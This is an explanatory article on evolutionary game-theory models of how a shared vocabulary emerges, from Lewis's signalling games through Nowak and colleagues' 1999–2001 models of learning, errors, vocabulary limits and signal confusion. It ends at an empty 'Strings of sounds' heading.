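# Evolutionary game theory and the emergence of language: the models of Nowak and colleagues and their time scales

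## Signalling games and evolution before 1999

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to study fights between animals. In 1999 Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and several colleagues began applying it to human language.

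English speakers call a certain animal a *dog* and French speakers call it a *chien*, though neither sound resembles the animal. Within each community, millions of people use the same word for it, although no authority chose it. Nowak, Plotkin and Krakauer (1999), in *The Evolutionary Language Game*, took up the old question of how a population arrives at a common vocabulary when its members start with no shared links between signals and objects. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) starts from the same problem, with many signals, possibly endless meanings, and no convention for matching them.

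Much of the machinery for an answer already existed in 1999. The game itself came from philosophy.

### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis, an American philosopher, described signalling games in *Convention* (1969). People often explain conventions as agreements, but the first speakers of a language had no language in which to agree. One of Lewis's examples is the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church would hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. The reverse would have worked just as well. The sexton and Paul Revere, who was waiting for the news, could agree on the code beforehand. Lewis wanted to know what could hold such a code in place without prior discussion.

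In a signalling game, a speaker who knows something sends a signal to a listener who does not, and the listener responds. Witzel (2010), in *Signaling games*, introduces the idea with vervet monkeys, which bark at a leopard and cough at an eagle. A monkey that hears the bark climbs a tree, and one that hears the cough hides in the undergrowth.

In a game with only these two predators and these two calls, chance picks the leopard or the eagle with equal odds in each round. The speaker sees the predator and makes one of the calls. The listener hears the call but doesn't see the predator, and has to prepare for a leopard or for an eagle. Both gain if the listener gets it right, and neither gains otherwise. Making a call doesn't reduce the speaker's gain, and a bark has no more natural connection with leopards than a cough does. Witzel calls the set-up a "worst-case scenario" because the players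 have only convention to go on.

A speaker's rule assigns a call to each predator, so there are four possible rules, and the listener also has four. The table below shows the payoff for each pair of rules, which is how many of the two predators the listener identifies correctly.

| Speaker's rule | Listener: bark means leopard, cough means eagle | Listener: bark means eagle, cough means leopard | Listener: always assume leopard | Listener: always assume eagle |
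| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bark for leopard, cough for eagle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cough for leopard, bark for eagle | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always bark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists look in such a table for Nash equilibria, sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The overview *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the standard definition, that each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. A cell is an equilibrium if there is no larger number in its column, where only the speaker's strategy changes, or in its row, where only the listener's changes.

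Six cells pass. Two of them are the perfect conventions, with a payoff of 2. In the other four, in the bottom right corner, the speaker makes the same call whichever predator appears and the listener makes the same guess whichever call it hears. Economists call this outcome pooling. The calls carry no information there, so the listener thinks leopard and eagle equally likely both before and after a bark. The listener therefore gains nothing by responding to the calls, and as long as the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by using different calls for different predators. Both would do better under either convention, but neither can reach one by changing strategy alone.

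If players may also choose their rules at random, the game has more equilibria. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013), in *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*, wrote Lewis's game as a full decision tree, found several equilibria, and needed a further argument to identify which is likely to prevail.

The two perfect conventions pose the harder problem for rational choice. Swapping the labels "bark" and "cough" turns one into the other, so any argument for the first is equally an argument for the second. What the speaker should do depends on what the listener expects, and what the listener should expect depends on what the speaker will do, so even clever players can't settle the choice by reasoning about each other. Lewis's solution relied on facts outside the payoff table, such as a precedent that both players remember or a feature that makes one option stand out. Precedent explains how a convention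 lasts much better than how it starts, because the first round has no precedent.

### Evolution in place of choice

A population can get out of the loop without anyone reasoning about it. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price published an analysis of animal fights in which the players don't choose their strategies. A strategy is a disposition an animal is born with, and its payoff is its effect on how many offspring the animal has.

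Their central idea was the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy which, once common, drives out any rare alternative. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an individual with strategy I that meets an individual with strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two things holds:

- E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I); or
- E(I, I) equals E(J, I), and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J).

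The first condition matters most because a rare newcomer meets almost only natives. The second breaks ties based on the payoffs from the occasional meetings between newcomers.

Now each individual alternates between speaking and listening, and its payoff is the average over the two roles. In a population where everybody barks for leopards and understands barks that way, a native scores 2 against another native. A newcomer with the opposite convention scores 0 against a native. A newcomer who speaks like a native but identifies only one predator correctly when listening scores 1.5. Any departure from the convention lowers the payoff, so each perfect convention is evolutionarily stable.

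Pooling fails the test. Suppose the natives always bark and always assume a leopard, for a payoff of 1. A newcomer who uses the bark-for-leopard convention also scores 1 with a native, so the first condition gives a tie. But two such newcomers score 2 with each other, while a native who meets one of them still scores 1, so the newcomers' share grows.

This result depends on leopards and eagles being equally common. If four sightings in five are leopards, and the natives call at random and always assume a leopard, they are right 80 per cent of the time. A newcomer who acts on their calls is right only half the time, so the newcomer's strategy cannot spread. Skyrms analyses such cases in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* and concludes that "evolution of signaling is no longer guaranteed". With three or more objects, neutrally stable strategies complicate matters further. No rare alternative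 can beat such a strategy, but some may do equally well and spread by drift.

Stability describes where a population may come to rest. For the route there, the usual tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978: a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With x for the share of individuals who use the first convention, f₁ for their average payoff and φ for the average over everybody, it reads

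dx/dt = x (f₁ − φ).

If 60 per cent of the population uses the first convention, 40 per cent uses the second, and individuals meet at random, someone using the first scores 2 in six meetings out of ten and 0 in the rest, so f₁ is 1.2. Likewise, f₂ is 0.8. The average φ is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. The first convention's share grows at a rate of 0.6 × (1.2 − 1.04) = 0.096, and the second's shrinks at the same rate.

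The arithmetic is easier to follow in whole generations. If everybody leaves offspring in proportion to payoff, and the offspring adopt the parent's convention, the next share is x f₁/φ, here 0.72/1.04, or 69 per cent. Over the next three generations the share rises to 84, 96 and 99.8 per cent, because the ratio between the two camps squares each time (1.5, 2.25, 5.06, 25.6, 657). Had the start been 40:60, the other convention would have won by the same steps, and at exactly 50:50 the smallest chance difference would decide which one wins. In this way a population can settle on one of two equally good conventions because it happens to be ahead, whereas Lewis's rational players could not settle the choice.

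In the same calculation, when 1 per cent of the population uses a convention, its users get a payoff of 0.02 each, while everyone else gets 1.98. Perfors (2002), in *Simulated Evolution of Language*, describes the general problem as a paradox: skill in communicating is an advantage only if many individuals have it, but many will come to have it only if it is an advantage. The paradox loses its force, for example, when the population is pooling among equally common objects, because the first signallers then do no worse than their neighbours.

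The example assumes that the population is large and mixes freely, that children copy without error, and that good communicators have more children. It starts with only two of the sixteen possible languages (four speaking rules times four listening rules), in an invented 60:40 split, and the equation cannot add others. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) reviewed a large family of models in which interaction turns disorder into agreement, such as a shared language. They criticised modellers in some of these fields for relying mostly on "vague plausibility arguments" and seldom testing their work against data.

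### Hurford's simulated learners

Children learn their vocabulary, whereas a monkey might inherit its calls, and the replicator equation does not represent learning. The linguist James Hurford included learning in a model ten years before Nowak's papers, in a 1989 article in the journal *Lingua*. The article concerned the sign as the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure understood it, a link between a sound and a concept that a person uses both to speak and to understand. The two uses do not logically have to match. An animal could bark when it sees a leopard but expect an eagle when it hears a bark.

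To allow for that possibility Hurford gave each simulated individual two tables of probabilities, one for speaking and one for listening. Nowak and colleagues, who acknowledge the similarity, later used the same pair: a speaking matrix P, with the probability that a speaker uses each signal for each object, and a listening matrix Q, with the probability that a listener takes each signal to mean each object. Hurford then compared three inborn ways of filling in the tables from a sample of other individuals' behaviour. The abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an online catalogue of the field, describes them:

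- An Imitator copies how others speak and, separately, how others listen.
- A Calculator listens in the way that best fits how others speak, and speaks in the way that best fits how others listen.
- A Saussurean copies how others speak, and then listens in a way that mirrors its own speaking.

A hypothetical example shows how the kinds of learner differ. Suppose the older generation barks for leopards and coughs for eagles, but takes a bark to mean an eagle and a cough to mean a leopard. Each kind of learner observes this generation and fills in its tables.

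| Learner | Says for leopard | Says for eagle | Takes a bark to mean | Takes a cough to mean | Payoff with an elder | Payoff with its own kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator | bark | cough | eagle | leopard | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator | cough | bark | leopard | eagle | 2 | 0 |
| Saussurean | bark | cough | leopard | eagle | 1 | 2 |

A Calculator communicates perfectly with its elders but cannot make itself understood to another Calculator. Two Saussureans understand each other completely, although each communicates only moderately well with its elders. Once the elders are gone, only communication between peers matters.

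Hurford's own simulations were more elaborate. Individuals carried different learning strategies, and better communicators left more offspring. The Saussurean strategy outcompeted the others, while Calculators could not preserve even a perfect code they started with. The codes changed as each generation learned from the one before, while the inborn strategies changed as selection favoured some learners over others.

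Vallejo and Taylor's later paper, *The Effects of Learning on the Evolution of Saussurean Communication*, supports the result, within limits. They simulated the contest again with populations of 128 to 512 agents over 2,000 to 3,000 generations. Calculators beat Imitators, and Saussureans usually took over the whole population. They thought the Saussurean strategy was likely to be evolutionarily stable but left the proof to others. They also found that the agents' speaking rules gradually became inborn, while their listening rules continued to depend on learning.

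Hurford's Calculators failed, but other learners that adapt to their audience can succeed in a slightly different set-up. Oliphant and Batali (1997), in *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication*, studied a learner similar to the Calculator. For each object, it picks the signal that others are most likely to understand, and it interprets each signal as the object for which others most often use it. Oliphant and Batali replaced individuals one at a time, whereas Hurford had replaced a whole generation at once. Their population became steadily better coordinated until it had a nearly perfect code.

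Oliphant had already found a more basic condition in the simulations of *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication* (1996). A shared code evolved when selection rewarded individuals for both sending and receiving well, but not when it rewarded only receiving, which Oliphant considered the more realistic case. A monkey that hears a warning escapes the leopard, but it is less obvious how the monkey that gave the warning benefits. Lewis's game removes this difficulty by definition, because both players gain from every success. Nowak and colleagues made the same assumption by rewarding speaker and listener equally.

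### Selection, and the pace of change

In psychology, Pinker and Bloom (1990) also defended the assumption that communicating well is an advantage. In *Natural language and natural selection*, they argued that the human capacity for language, like other complex biological systems, evolved by natural selection, but they had no mathematical model of how this might have happened. Ten years later Pinker (2000), in *Survival of the clearest*, remarked that language leaves no fossils and welcomed evolutionary game theory for revealing how selection could have shaped some of its defining features. Such a model shows that selection could have produced these features, but evidence that it did so in our ancestors has to come from elsewhere.

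"Evolution" has two senses in this literature that are easily confused. Hurford (2003), in *The Language Mosaic and its Evolution*, distinguishes the biological capacity for language from the structures of individual languages, and holds that both need an evolutionary explanation. A language's vocabulary can change completely without any change in its speakers' genes.

A model of language may describe any of four processes, each with its own pace. The first is conversation, in which a speaker and a listener try to understand each other with the words they have. A single round of Lewis's game is a minimal version of this. The second is learning over a lifetime, as a person picks up words and adjusts them to the people around them. The third is transmission over generations, in which children learn from their elders and pass on a slightly different language. The fourth is genetic change in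 the capacity to learn and use language.

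## 1999: how a population comes to share a vocabulary

In the 1999 model of Nowak and colleagues, simulated individuals inherit only a way of learning, not a vocabulary. Each individual observes which signals one or more members of the previous generation use for which objects, and builds its own vocabulary from these observations. How well it communicates affects how many children it has, or how many learners copy it.

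In the model, a language is a set of links between signals and objects, with no grammar. An "object" can be an animal, a person, an action or an event.

### The two matrices and the payoff

Suppose there are n objects and m signals. The speaking matrix P has a row for each object and a column for each signal, and its entry for object i and signal j is pᵢⱼ. The listening matrix Q has a row for each signal and a column for each object, and its entry for signal j and object i is qⱼᵢ. Every row in either matrix adds up to 1, because a speaker always makes some signal and a listener always guesses some object.

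Take a speaker with matrices P and Q and a listener with matrices P′ and Q′. When the speaker sees object i, the listener guesses correctly with probability Σⱼ pᵢⱼ q′ⱼᵢ: the chance that the speaker uses signal j, times the chance that the listener takes j to mean i, added up over all the signals. Adding up over the objects as well gives the number of objects that the speaker can expect to convey. The payoff is the average over the two directions of talk:

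F(L, L′) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ q′ⱼᵢ + p′ᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ).

Both partners receive this payoff, so the model cannot represent deceit, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge. Every object also counts equally, so a word for "leopard" is worth no more than a word for "pebble".

Between two people with the same language, the payoff can't exceed the smaller of n and m. Five signals can convey at most five objects, however many objects there are. When n and m are equal, the payoff reaches its maximum only if speakers use a separate signal for each object and listeners always match each signal to the object it stands for.

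For any way of speaking, the best way of listening is to take each signal to mean the object that speakers most often use it for. Learners in the model instead guess what a signal means in proportion to their experience.

### One child learning by sampling

A child in the model keeps a tally, the association matrix A. Its entry aᵢⱼ is the number of times the child has observed someone using signal j for object i. In the basic version, the child observes its parent's response to each object k times. It then derives both of its matrices from the one tally:

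pᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (total of row i), and qⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ / (total of column j).

For example, take a parent who barks at four leopards in five, coughs at the fifth, and always coughs at eagles. The child observes five responses to each predator and happens to get this tally:

| | Bark | Cough | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leopard | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Eagle | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The rows show how the child will speak. It will bark at leopards three times in five and always cough at eagles. The columns show how it will interpret calls. It will always take a bark to mean a leopard, and it will take a cough to mean an eagle five times in seven.

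Two individuals with this child's language convey "leopard" with probability 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 2/7 = 5/7. They also convey "eagle" with probability 5/7, so their payoff is about 1.43 out of 2. Their payoff would be 1.6 if they always took a cough to mean an eagle. If the parent's tally had been four barks and one cough for leopards and five coughs for eagles, two individuals like the parent would have a payoff of about 1.67.

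So the language has become slightly worse in one generation, although the child heard every signal correctly and always knew which predator its parent meant. (The last assumption is generous, since real children often have to guess what a word refers to.) The more responses the child observes, the closer its speech comes to its parent's. With k = 1, it hears one signal for each object and always uses that signal.

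This learner is a Saussurean in Hurford's sense, because it uses the same tally to speak and to listen. Even so, individuals do not always communicate best with others who share their language. Nowak and colleagues found two tallies for two objects and two signals whose languages score 1.195 with each other, but only 1.187 and 1.189 with themselves. Each language does better when it is rare, so neither can drive out the other.

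### Why synonyms disappear and homonyms stay

Without natural selection, the proportion of barks changes at random from one generation to the next. The grandchild samples five responses to leopards from a parent who barks 60 per cent of the time, and may end up barking 40 or 80 per cent of the time. This continues until some descendant hears five barks out of five, or five coughs out of five. The proportion is then fixed, because a child cannot learn a response its parent never makes. On average, the proportion neither rises nor falls, so a line that starts at 60 per cent ends in pure barking six times in ten and in pure coughing four times in ten.

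In either case, the line ends up with only one signal for "leopard". If that signal is the bark, the language is perfect. If it is the cough, the cough is now a homonym meaning both "leopard" and "eagle", and the payoff drops to 1. Further sampling can never repair this, because every later child hears only coughs.

Nowak and colleagues used this asymmetry to explain why exact synonyms are rare while most common words have several meanings. In the child's tally, signals compete for an object because the proportions in each row of P must add up to 1, but objects do not compete for a signal in the same way. A learner who cares only about what people say when they see a leopard has no reason to notice that they say the same thing when they see an eagle.

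The pattern also appeared in a rather different model. In *The evolutionary language game: An orthogonal approach* (Lenaerts, Jansen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2005), individuals of the same generation name objects to each other and adjust their vocabularies after each success or failure. When there were more words than meanings, the surplus words fell out of use, and when there were fewer, some words kept several meanings. The second result is weaker support than it looks, because with fewer words than meanings, some words must have several meanings if every meaning is to have a word.

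Sampling doesn't explain everything about homonyms. *Languages are efficient, but for whom?* (Trott and Bergen, 2022) examines the linguist George Zipf's law that frequent words have more meanings than rare ones. In the 1999 model every object comes up equally often, so the model has no frequent or rare words to compare. Trott and Bergen consider the idea that speakers prefer to reuse already frequent words. But languages keep thousands of separate words, which suggests an opposing pressure from listeners.

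### The simulations

With sampling alone, luck determines whether a population ends up with a good language or a bad one. To see what selection adds, Nowak and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals with five objects and up to five signals. Each individual started with a tally of random numbers between 0 and 1, so a pair could initially convey roughly one object in five, no better than guessing.

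In each generation, every individual talked to every other and added up the payoffs. The program then created 100 new individuals and gave each a single parent. An individual's chance of being chosen as a parent was proportional to its total payoff. The new generation learned by sampling and replaced the old one.

Under this *parental learning*, the population reached a common language in all 80 runs, 20 for each of four values of k (1, 4, 7 and 10). In the final languages each object had exactly one signal, but some signals stood for more than one object. Most runs ended with a payoff of 5 or 4, and a few with 3. (The paper's figures show 10, 8 and 6, because they leave out the ½ in the formula.)

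For a language of this kind, the payoff is the number of different signals in use. If one signal stands for two objects, a listener guesses each of them correctly half the time, so the signal contributes 1. A payoff of 4 therefore means that two objects share a signal and a fifth signal is unused. The population changed more slowly when children sampled more responses, since children who hear ten responses copy a mixed habit more accurately than children who hear one, but the extra sampling barely affected the final payoff.

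Under *role-model learning*, successful communicators have a reputation, and the young prefer to copy them. Each learner picks K individuals from the previous generation, with probability proportional to payoff, as before, and observes one response to each object from each of them. With K = 1, this is identical to parental learning. With several role models, the population took much longer to converge but ended with a higher payoff, and with K = 10 all 20 runs reached the maximum. In a larger set of 100 runs per value, K = 4, 7 and 10 did about equally well, and K = 1 did clearly worse. This is probably because a mixture of role models preserves alternatives for longer, which gives selection more time to act on them.

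Under *random learning*, the young copy K members of the previous generation regardless of payoff. The population still reached a common language, though more slowly, and that language was better than the random one at the start. It improved without selection because sampling eventually leaves each object with one signal, and such languages are on average better than those that use several signals for the same object.

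There are 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to give each of five objects one of five signals. Only 120 of them (4 per cent) use all five signals and get the perfect score of 5. Another 1,200 score 4, and 1,500 score 3. The average is about 3.4. Nowak and colleagues counted the languages for four objects and four signals and found that 24 of 256 are perfect. They also showed that most languages are perfect when there are far more signals than objects, because two objects then rarely get the same signal. They remarked that much of the improvement in Hurford's 1989 simulations, in which learners sampled at random, came from this kind of chance.

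Nowak and colleagues compared the methods directly by letting them compete in a population of 200. At first, 80 per cent of individuals copied random elders and 20 per cent copied their parents, and children inherited the method. The random learners became rarer while the language was still improving, because those who copy a parent copy someone who has done well enough to reproduce. Once everybody spoke the same language, neither method had an advantage, and which one prevailed depended on random drift.

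Nowak and colleagues also tested whether learners do better by copying other people as well as a parent. When the other people were chosen at random, individuals who copied only a parent took over in all ten runs. When the other people were successful communicators, parent-only learners took over in 55 runs out of 100, learners who also copied between one and four other people took over in 36, and nine runs were undecided after 1,000 generations. They called this inconclusive and thought the number of people copied made little difference. But the runs began with equal numbers of five kinds of learner, so parent-only learners should have won only about 20 if the choice made no difference, and copying only a parent seems to be an advantage.

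### Mistakes in learning

In the next set of simulations, a learner had a small probability of recording a randomly chosen signal instead of the one it observed. These errors in learning a vocabulary limit a language differently than mishearing a known word in conversation does.

| Error rate | Learning from the parent | Learning from a random individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | (no runs) | common language, as without errors |
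| 0.0001 | much as without errors | common language, with occasional disturbances |
| 0.001 | much as without errors | common language, with constant fluctuations |
| 0.01 | every run reaches the maximum payoff of 5 | no common language |
| 0.1 | no efficient language | (no runs) |

The result for parental learning at 0.01 is surprising, because learners who make more mistakes end up with a better language. Without errors, a population that has settled on a payoff of 4 is stuck there, because everybody speaks alike and selection has no variation to act on. Errors keep reintroducing that variation.

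Suppose that everyone coughs for both leopards and eagles, and that a learner mistakenly starts to use the unused fifth signal for eagles. If the others don't understand the new signal, the innovator scores 3.75 with them, slightly less than the 4 they score with one another. Two innovators score 5 with each other, so innovators do better than the others once more than one person in six uses the new signal. Because the initial disadvantage is small, the signal might spread by chance to seventeen people in a population of 100, and selection would then favor it.

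At an error rate of 0.01, with 100 learners observing five objects once each, about five entries per generation are random. At 0.0001, one random entry appears every 20 generations, which is too rare to help within the length of the simulations. At 0.1, there are 50 per generation, more than selection can remove. The best rate lies between these extremes. Nowak and colleagues compared this to simulated annealing, an optimisation method in which a program makes random moves to avoid getting stuck at a mediocre solution. They also wondered whether children make small errors in order to learn better. The simulations provide little support for that idea. The best error rate presumably depends on the size of the population and of the vocabulary, and they tried only one of each.

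In the contest between methods, errors made the outcome decisive. The random learners died out in all ten runs, and every population reached the maximum payoff. (The text of the paper gives the error rate as 0.001, and the caption to the figure gives 0.01.)

Random learners are much more vulnerable to errors because only chance removes them. In a population of 100, the words that two individuals use for "eagle" can be traced back through the people they learned from to a single person, on average 100 generations earlier. At an error rate of 0.01, the two lines of learning together accumulate an average of two errors over that time, so the two individuals often disagree. At 0.001, the average is 0.2 errors, and they usually agree.

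### Whether copying alone can produce a common language

Nowak's accounts of random learning seem inconsistent. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, repeated the 1999 conclusion that a population comes to share a language whether children learn from their parents, the best communicators or random individuals, although random learners end up with a lower payoff. In the same year, Nowak and the mathematician Natalia Komarova wrote that no coherent language will evolve if children learn without regard to payoff.

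Whether random copying gives a population a lasting shared vocabulary depends on the error rate and the population size. Without errors, copying in a finite population always ends in uniformity, because a signal that has dropped out of use for an object never comes back. With errors, uniformity lasts only if two individuals' chains of teachers, traced back, reach a common teacher before many mistakes accumulate. In a population of 10,000, this takes 10,000 generations on average, and an error rate of 0.0001 has the same effect as a rate of 0.01 among 100 individuals. Nowak and Komarova were mostly concerned with large populations and learners who make mistakes, and in those conditions random copying does little to keep a language uniform. The 1999 finding holds for small groups that copy almost perfectly.

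Nowak and colleagues had another reason for thinking that communication must improve survival or reproduction. If it doesn't, selection won't act against individuals who don't learn, and people who speak gibberish could eventually dominate.

Whether payoffs shaped actual languages is harder to establish. Solan, Ruppin and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of language diversity*, looked for evidence in the number of languages in the world. They placed ten groups of 50 individuals on separate islands, used the matrices and payoff of the 1999 model, and let 1 per cent of each group migrate in every generation. When payoff had no effect on births, a single language took over all the islands after about 2,000 generations. When better communicators had more children, the islands soon formed ten distinct languages, six of which remained after 800 generations. Several languages could coexist as long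 as migration stayed below about 4 per cent. Because the world has thousands of languages, Solan and colleagues took these results as support for the view that language increases fitness.

The inference is indirect. It rules out drift only if migration between prehistoric groups was not extremely low, as Solan and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows the rates. Their simulations of role-model learning also ended in a single language, whereas in an earlier model by Daniel Nettle, copying high-status people did much to preserve diversity. Solan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the models represent status, which in Nettle's model did not depend on how well a person communicates.

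### How large a vocabulary can survive

Every language has words for far more than five objects. Nowak and Komarova worked out how the limit depends on errors, using a simplified model that they could solve on paper. The model assumes a population large enough that chance plays no part. An individual either has a given link between a signal and an object or lacks it. A child learns from one parent, misses each of the parent's links with probability u, and never forms a link that the parent didn't have. Under these assumptions, the vocabulary can contain at most 1/(2u) signal-object pairs.

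To derive this number, suppose that the vocabulary has n words and that a fraction x of the population knows each word.

- Someone who knows all n words has a payoff of nx, because each word works with a fraction x of listeners.
- The average person knows nx words, and so has a payoff of nx².
- Only parents with the complete vocabulary can have children with the complete vocabulary, and such a child misses nothing with probability (1 − u)ⁿ.

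The share x of people with the complete vocabulary holds steady when their extra children exactly make up for those of their children who miss a word. Then (nx / nx²)(1 − u)ⁿ = 1, so x = (1 − u)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−un) for small u. The average payoff is about n e^(−2un). It rises with n up to n = 1/(2u) and falls beyond that, because a larger vocabulary leaves people with fewer words in common.

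When a language holds as many words as it can, each person knows about 61 per cent of the vocabulary, and two people share about 37 per cent of it. If children miss one link in a thousand, the language can hold 500 words. A typical speaker then knows about 300 of them and shares about 180 with a neighbour.

Plotkin and Nowak estimate that a reader of their paper knows about 50,000 words. Under the formula, the average speaker could know that many only if a child missed no more than about one in 165,000 of its parent's words. Children are surely less reliable than that, but they can also learn from friends the words they miss at home. The simplified model leaves out this second source of words.

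In simulations where learners could also form wrong links, populations still reached a common vocabulary as long as errors were rare enough. This vocabulary was usually close to the best possible, with some homonyms and synonyms left over. The population occasionally switched to another vocabulary, much as the words of a language change. Pawlowitsch (2005), in *How much ambiguity can persist?*, later worked out which imperfect vocabularies can resist replacement.

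### Children born or learners attracted

In all these models, the payoff determines how many copies an individual's language leaves in the next generation. Good communicators may have more surviving children, who learn from them, or more people may choose to learn from them. Nowak and colleagues used the same algorithm for both cases when each learner had one parent or one role model.

The replicator equation doesn't change either. In the example of the two rival conventions, where a convention's next share was x f₁/φ, f₁ can stand for the average number of children its users have or the average number of learners who copy them. Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi (2002) likewise write in *Computational and evolutionary aspects of language* that their equation for the spread of grammars can be read "in a purely cultural sense".

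The speed depends greatly on which reading is chosen. In the example, a majority of 60 per cent grew to 99.8 per cent in four generations because calls about leopards and eagles accounted for all the differences in the number of children, which is hardly realistic. If each individual gets 99 points from the rest of life (food, health, luck) and at most 2 from the calls, the same growth takes about 400 generations. The advantage is not diluted in this way when learners deliberately seek out good communicators. A few admired speakers can also have dozens of imitators each, while the number of children anyone can raise is limited.

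In the 1999 simulations each individual learns once and then speaks the same way for life, so even role-model learning moves in steps of one generation. But a step of the equation is only a round of talking and copying, and it may last months if the learners are newcomers to a group who adopt the words of its most successful speakers. Lenaerts and colleagues stress this difference between "genetic" and "cultural" time. They criticise the 1999 model for passing language only from one generation to the next, and in their own model individuals learn from their peers. Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi likewise place changes in languages on a faster timescale than genetic changes in the capacity to learn them.

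Imitation alone can explain how a vocabulary spreads, but the ability to learn one must still increase people's number of offspring to persist, for the reason Nowak and colleagues gave about gibberish. They also noted that, because of this distinction, selection can maintain a useful way of learning even if particular habits people acquire by it harm them.

None of these models estimates how many years a human population needed to agree on its first words. At 25 years per generation, Solan and colleagues' 2,000 generations would be 50,000 years, but they did not measure the payoffs, migration rate or group size in any real population, and other values would give a different number of generations. The simulations do support comparisons, for instance that random learning takes longer than parental learning to produce a common language.

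## 1999 to 2001: from sounds to words to sentences

Listeners in the 1999 vocabulary simulations misunderstand a signal only when they link it to a different object than the speaker does. Real listeners also confuse similar sounds, and the more sounds a group uses, the more alike some of them must be. Nowak and his colleagues worked out how much this confusion limits a language, and then why people might have begun to combine sounds into words and words into sentences.

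### The error limit

Nowak, Krakauer and Dress (1999), in *An error limit for the evolution of language*, argued that confusion puts a ceiling on what a group can gain by adding signals. In their later account of the argument, Plotkin and Nowak add a third table to the speaking matrix P and the listening matrix Q. This is the confusion matrix U, whose entry uⱼₖ is the probability that a listener hears signal k when the speaker makes signal j. With this extra step between speaking and listening, the payoff of a shared language becomes

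F = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ pᵢⱼ uⱼₖ qₖᵢ.

Suppose that everybody uses the same perfect code, with one signal for each object. Then the payoff is the sum of the chances that a listener hears each signal correctly. Those chances depend on how much the signals resemble one another. Write sᵢₖ for the similarity of signals i and k, which is 1 for identical signals and less for others, and Sᵢ for signal i's total similarity to all the signals, itself included. The chance of hearing i as k is sᵢₖ/Sᵢ, so the chance of hearing i correctly is 1/Sᵢ and

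F = Σᵢ 1/Sᵢ.

A signal that resembles no other contributes 1. Two signals that sound exactly alike contribute a half each, so together they contribute only as much as one distinct signal.

Now let the signals differ in only one respect, such as pitch, so that each has a position on a line from 0 to 1. Similarity falls with distance d as e^(−αd), where a larger α means a sharper ear. If α is 10, two sounds a tenth of the line apart have a similarity of 0.37, and two sounds half the line apart have a similarity of 0.007. For evenly spaced signals, the formula gives these payoffs:

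| Number of signals | Payoff when α = 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 4.39 |
| 11 | 5.58 |
| more and more | approaches 5.69 |

The first few signals are rarely confused with one another, but after about ten, new ones add almost nothing. When m is large, a signal in the middle of the line has a total similarity of about 2m/α, so it contributes about α/(2m). Together, m such signals contribute about α/2, regardless of m. Signals near the ends contribute a little more because they have neighbours on only one side.

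Crowding extra signals at the two ends raises the payoff slightly further, but no arrangement reaches 1 + α/2, which is 6 in this example. Plotkin and Nowak state this bound, which has a short proof.

- Spread an imaginary weight along the line, with ½ at each end and α/2 evenly in between, for a total of 1 + α/2. Take a point at distance x from the left end and add up its similarity to all this weight. The ends contribute ½e^(−αx) + ½e^(−α(1−x)), and the stretch between them contributes 1 minus the same amount. The sum is 1 wherever the point lies.
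- Give each real signal a weight of 1/Sᵢ. These weights add up to F.
- Define the overlap of two sets of weights as the sum, over all pairs, of weight times weight times similarity. By the first step, the signals' weights have an overlap of F with the imaginary weights, and the imaginary weights have an overlap of 1 + α/2 with themselves.
- The overlap of the signals' weights with themselves is Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖ/(SᵢSₖ). Because 1/(SᵢSₖ) is never more than the average of 1/Sᵢ² and 1/Sₖ², this sum is at most F.
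- With exponentially falling similarity, overlap obeys the same rule as the dot product of two vectors (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality): the square of the overlap between two sets is at most the product of their overlaps with themselves. So F² ≤ F(1 + α/2), and F ≤ 1 + α/2.

Reaching the upper limit would require the two sets of weights to coincide, but a finite number of signals cannot cover the line evenly. A similar limit exists when sounds differ in several respects, as long as the range of possible sounds is bounded. Better discrimination between sounds raises the limit only linearly, so doubling α from 10 to 20 raises it from 6 to 11.

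So far every object has counted equally, but when some matter more than others, an extra signal can lower the total value of communication. Suppose that α is 2 and a group has two signals, at opposite ends of the line, for leopards and eagles. A listener hears each correctly 88 per cent of the time. Adding a third signal for pebbles, halfway along the line, would raise the number of objects conveyed from 1.76 to 1.91, but it would cut the chance of hearing each predator call correctly to 67 per cent. If understanding a predator call is worth ten times as much as understanding the pebble signal, the total value falls from 17.6 to 13.9. Selection would then favour a few clear signals for the most important objects, which is how Nowak and colleagues explained the small repertoires of animals such as vervet monkeys.

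Whether noise was a problem for our ancestors is an empirical question. According to *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models*, researchers on the origin of language have virtually ignored what happens to a call between the caller and the listener. As the title indicates, the orangutans' calls did not fit the models. Such field measurements can show whether confusion was a serious problem for apes, but the ceiling still holds wherever signals can be confused, because it follows from the mathematics.

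### Strings of sounds

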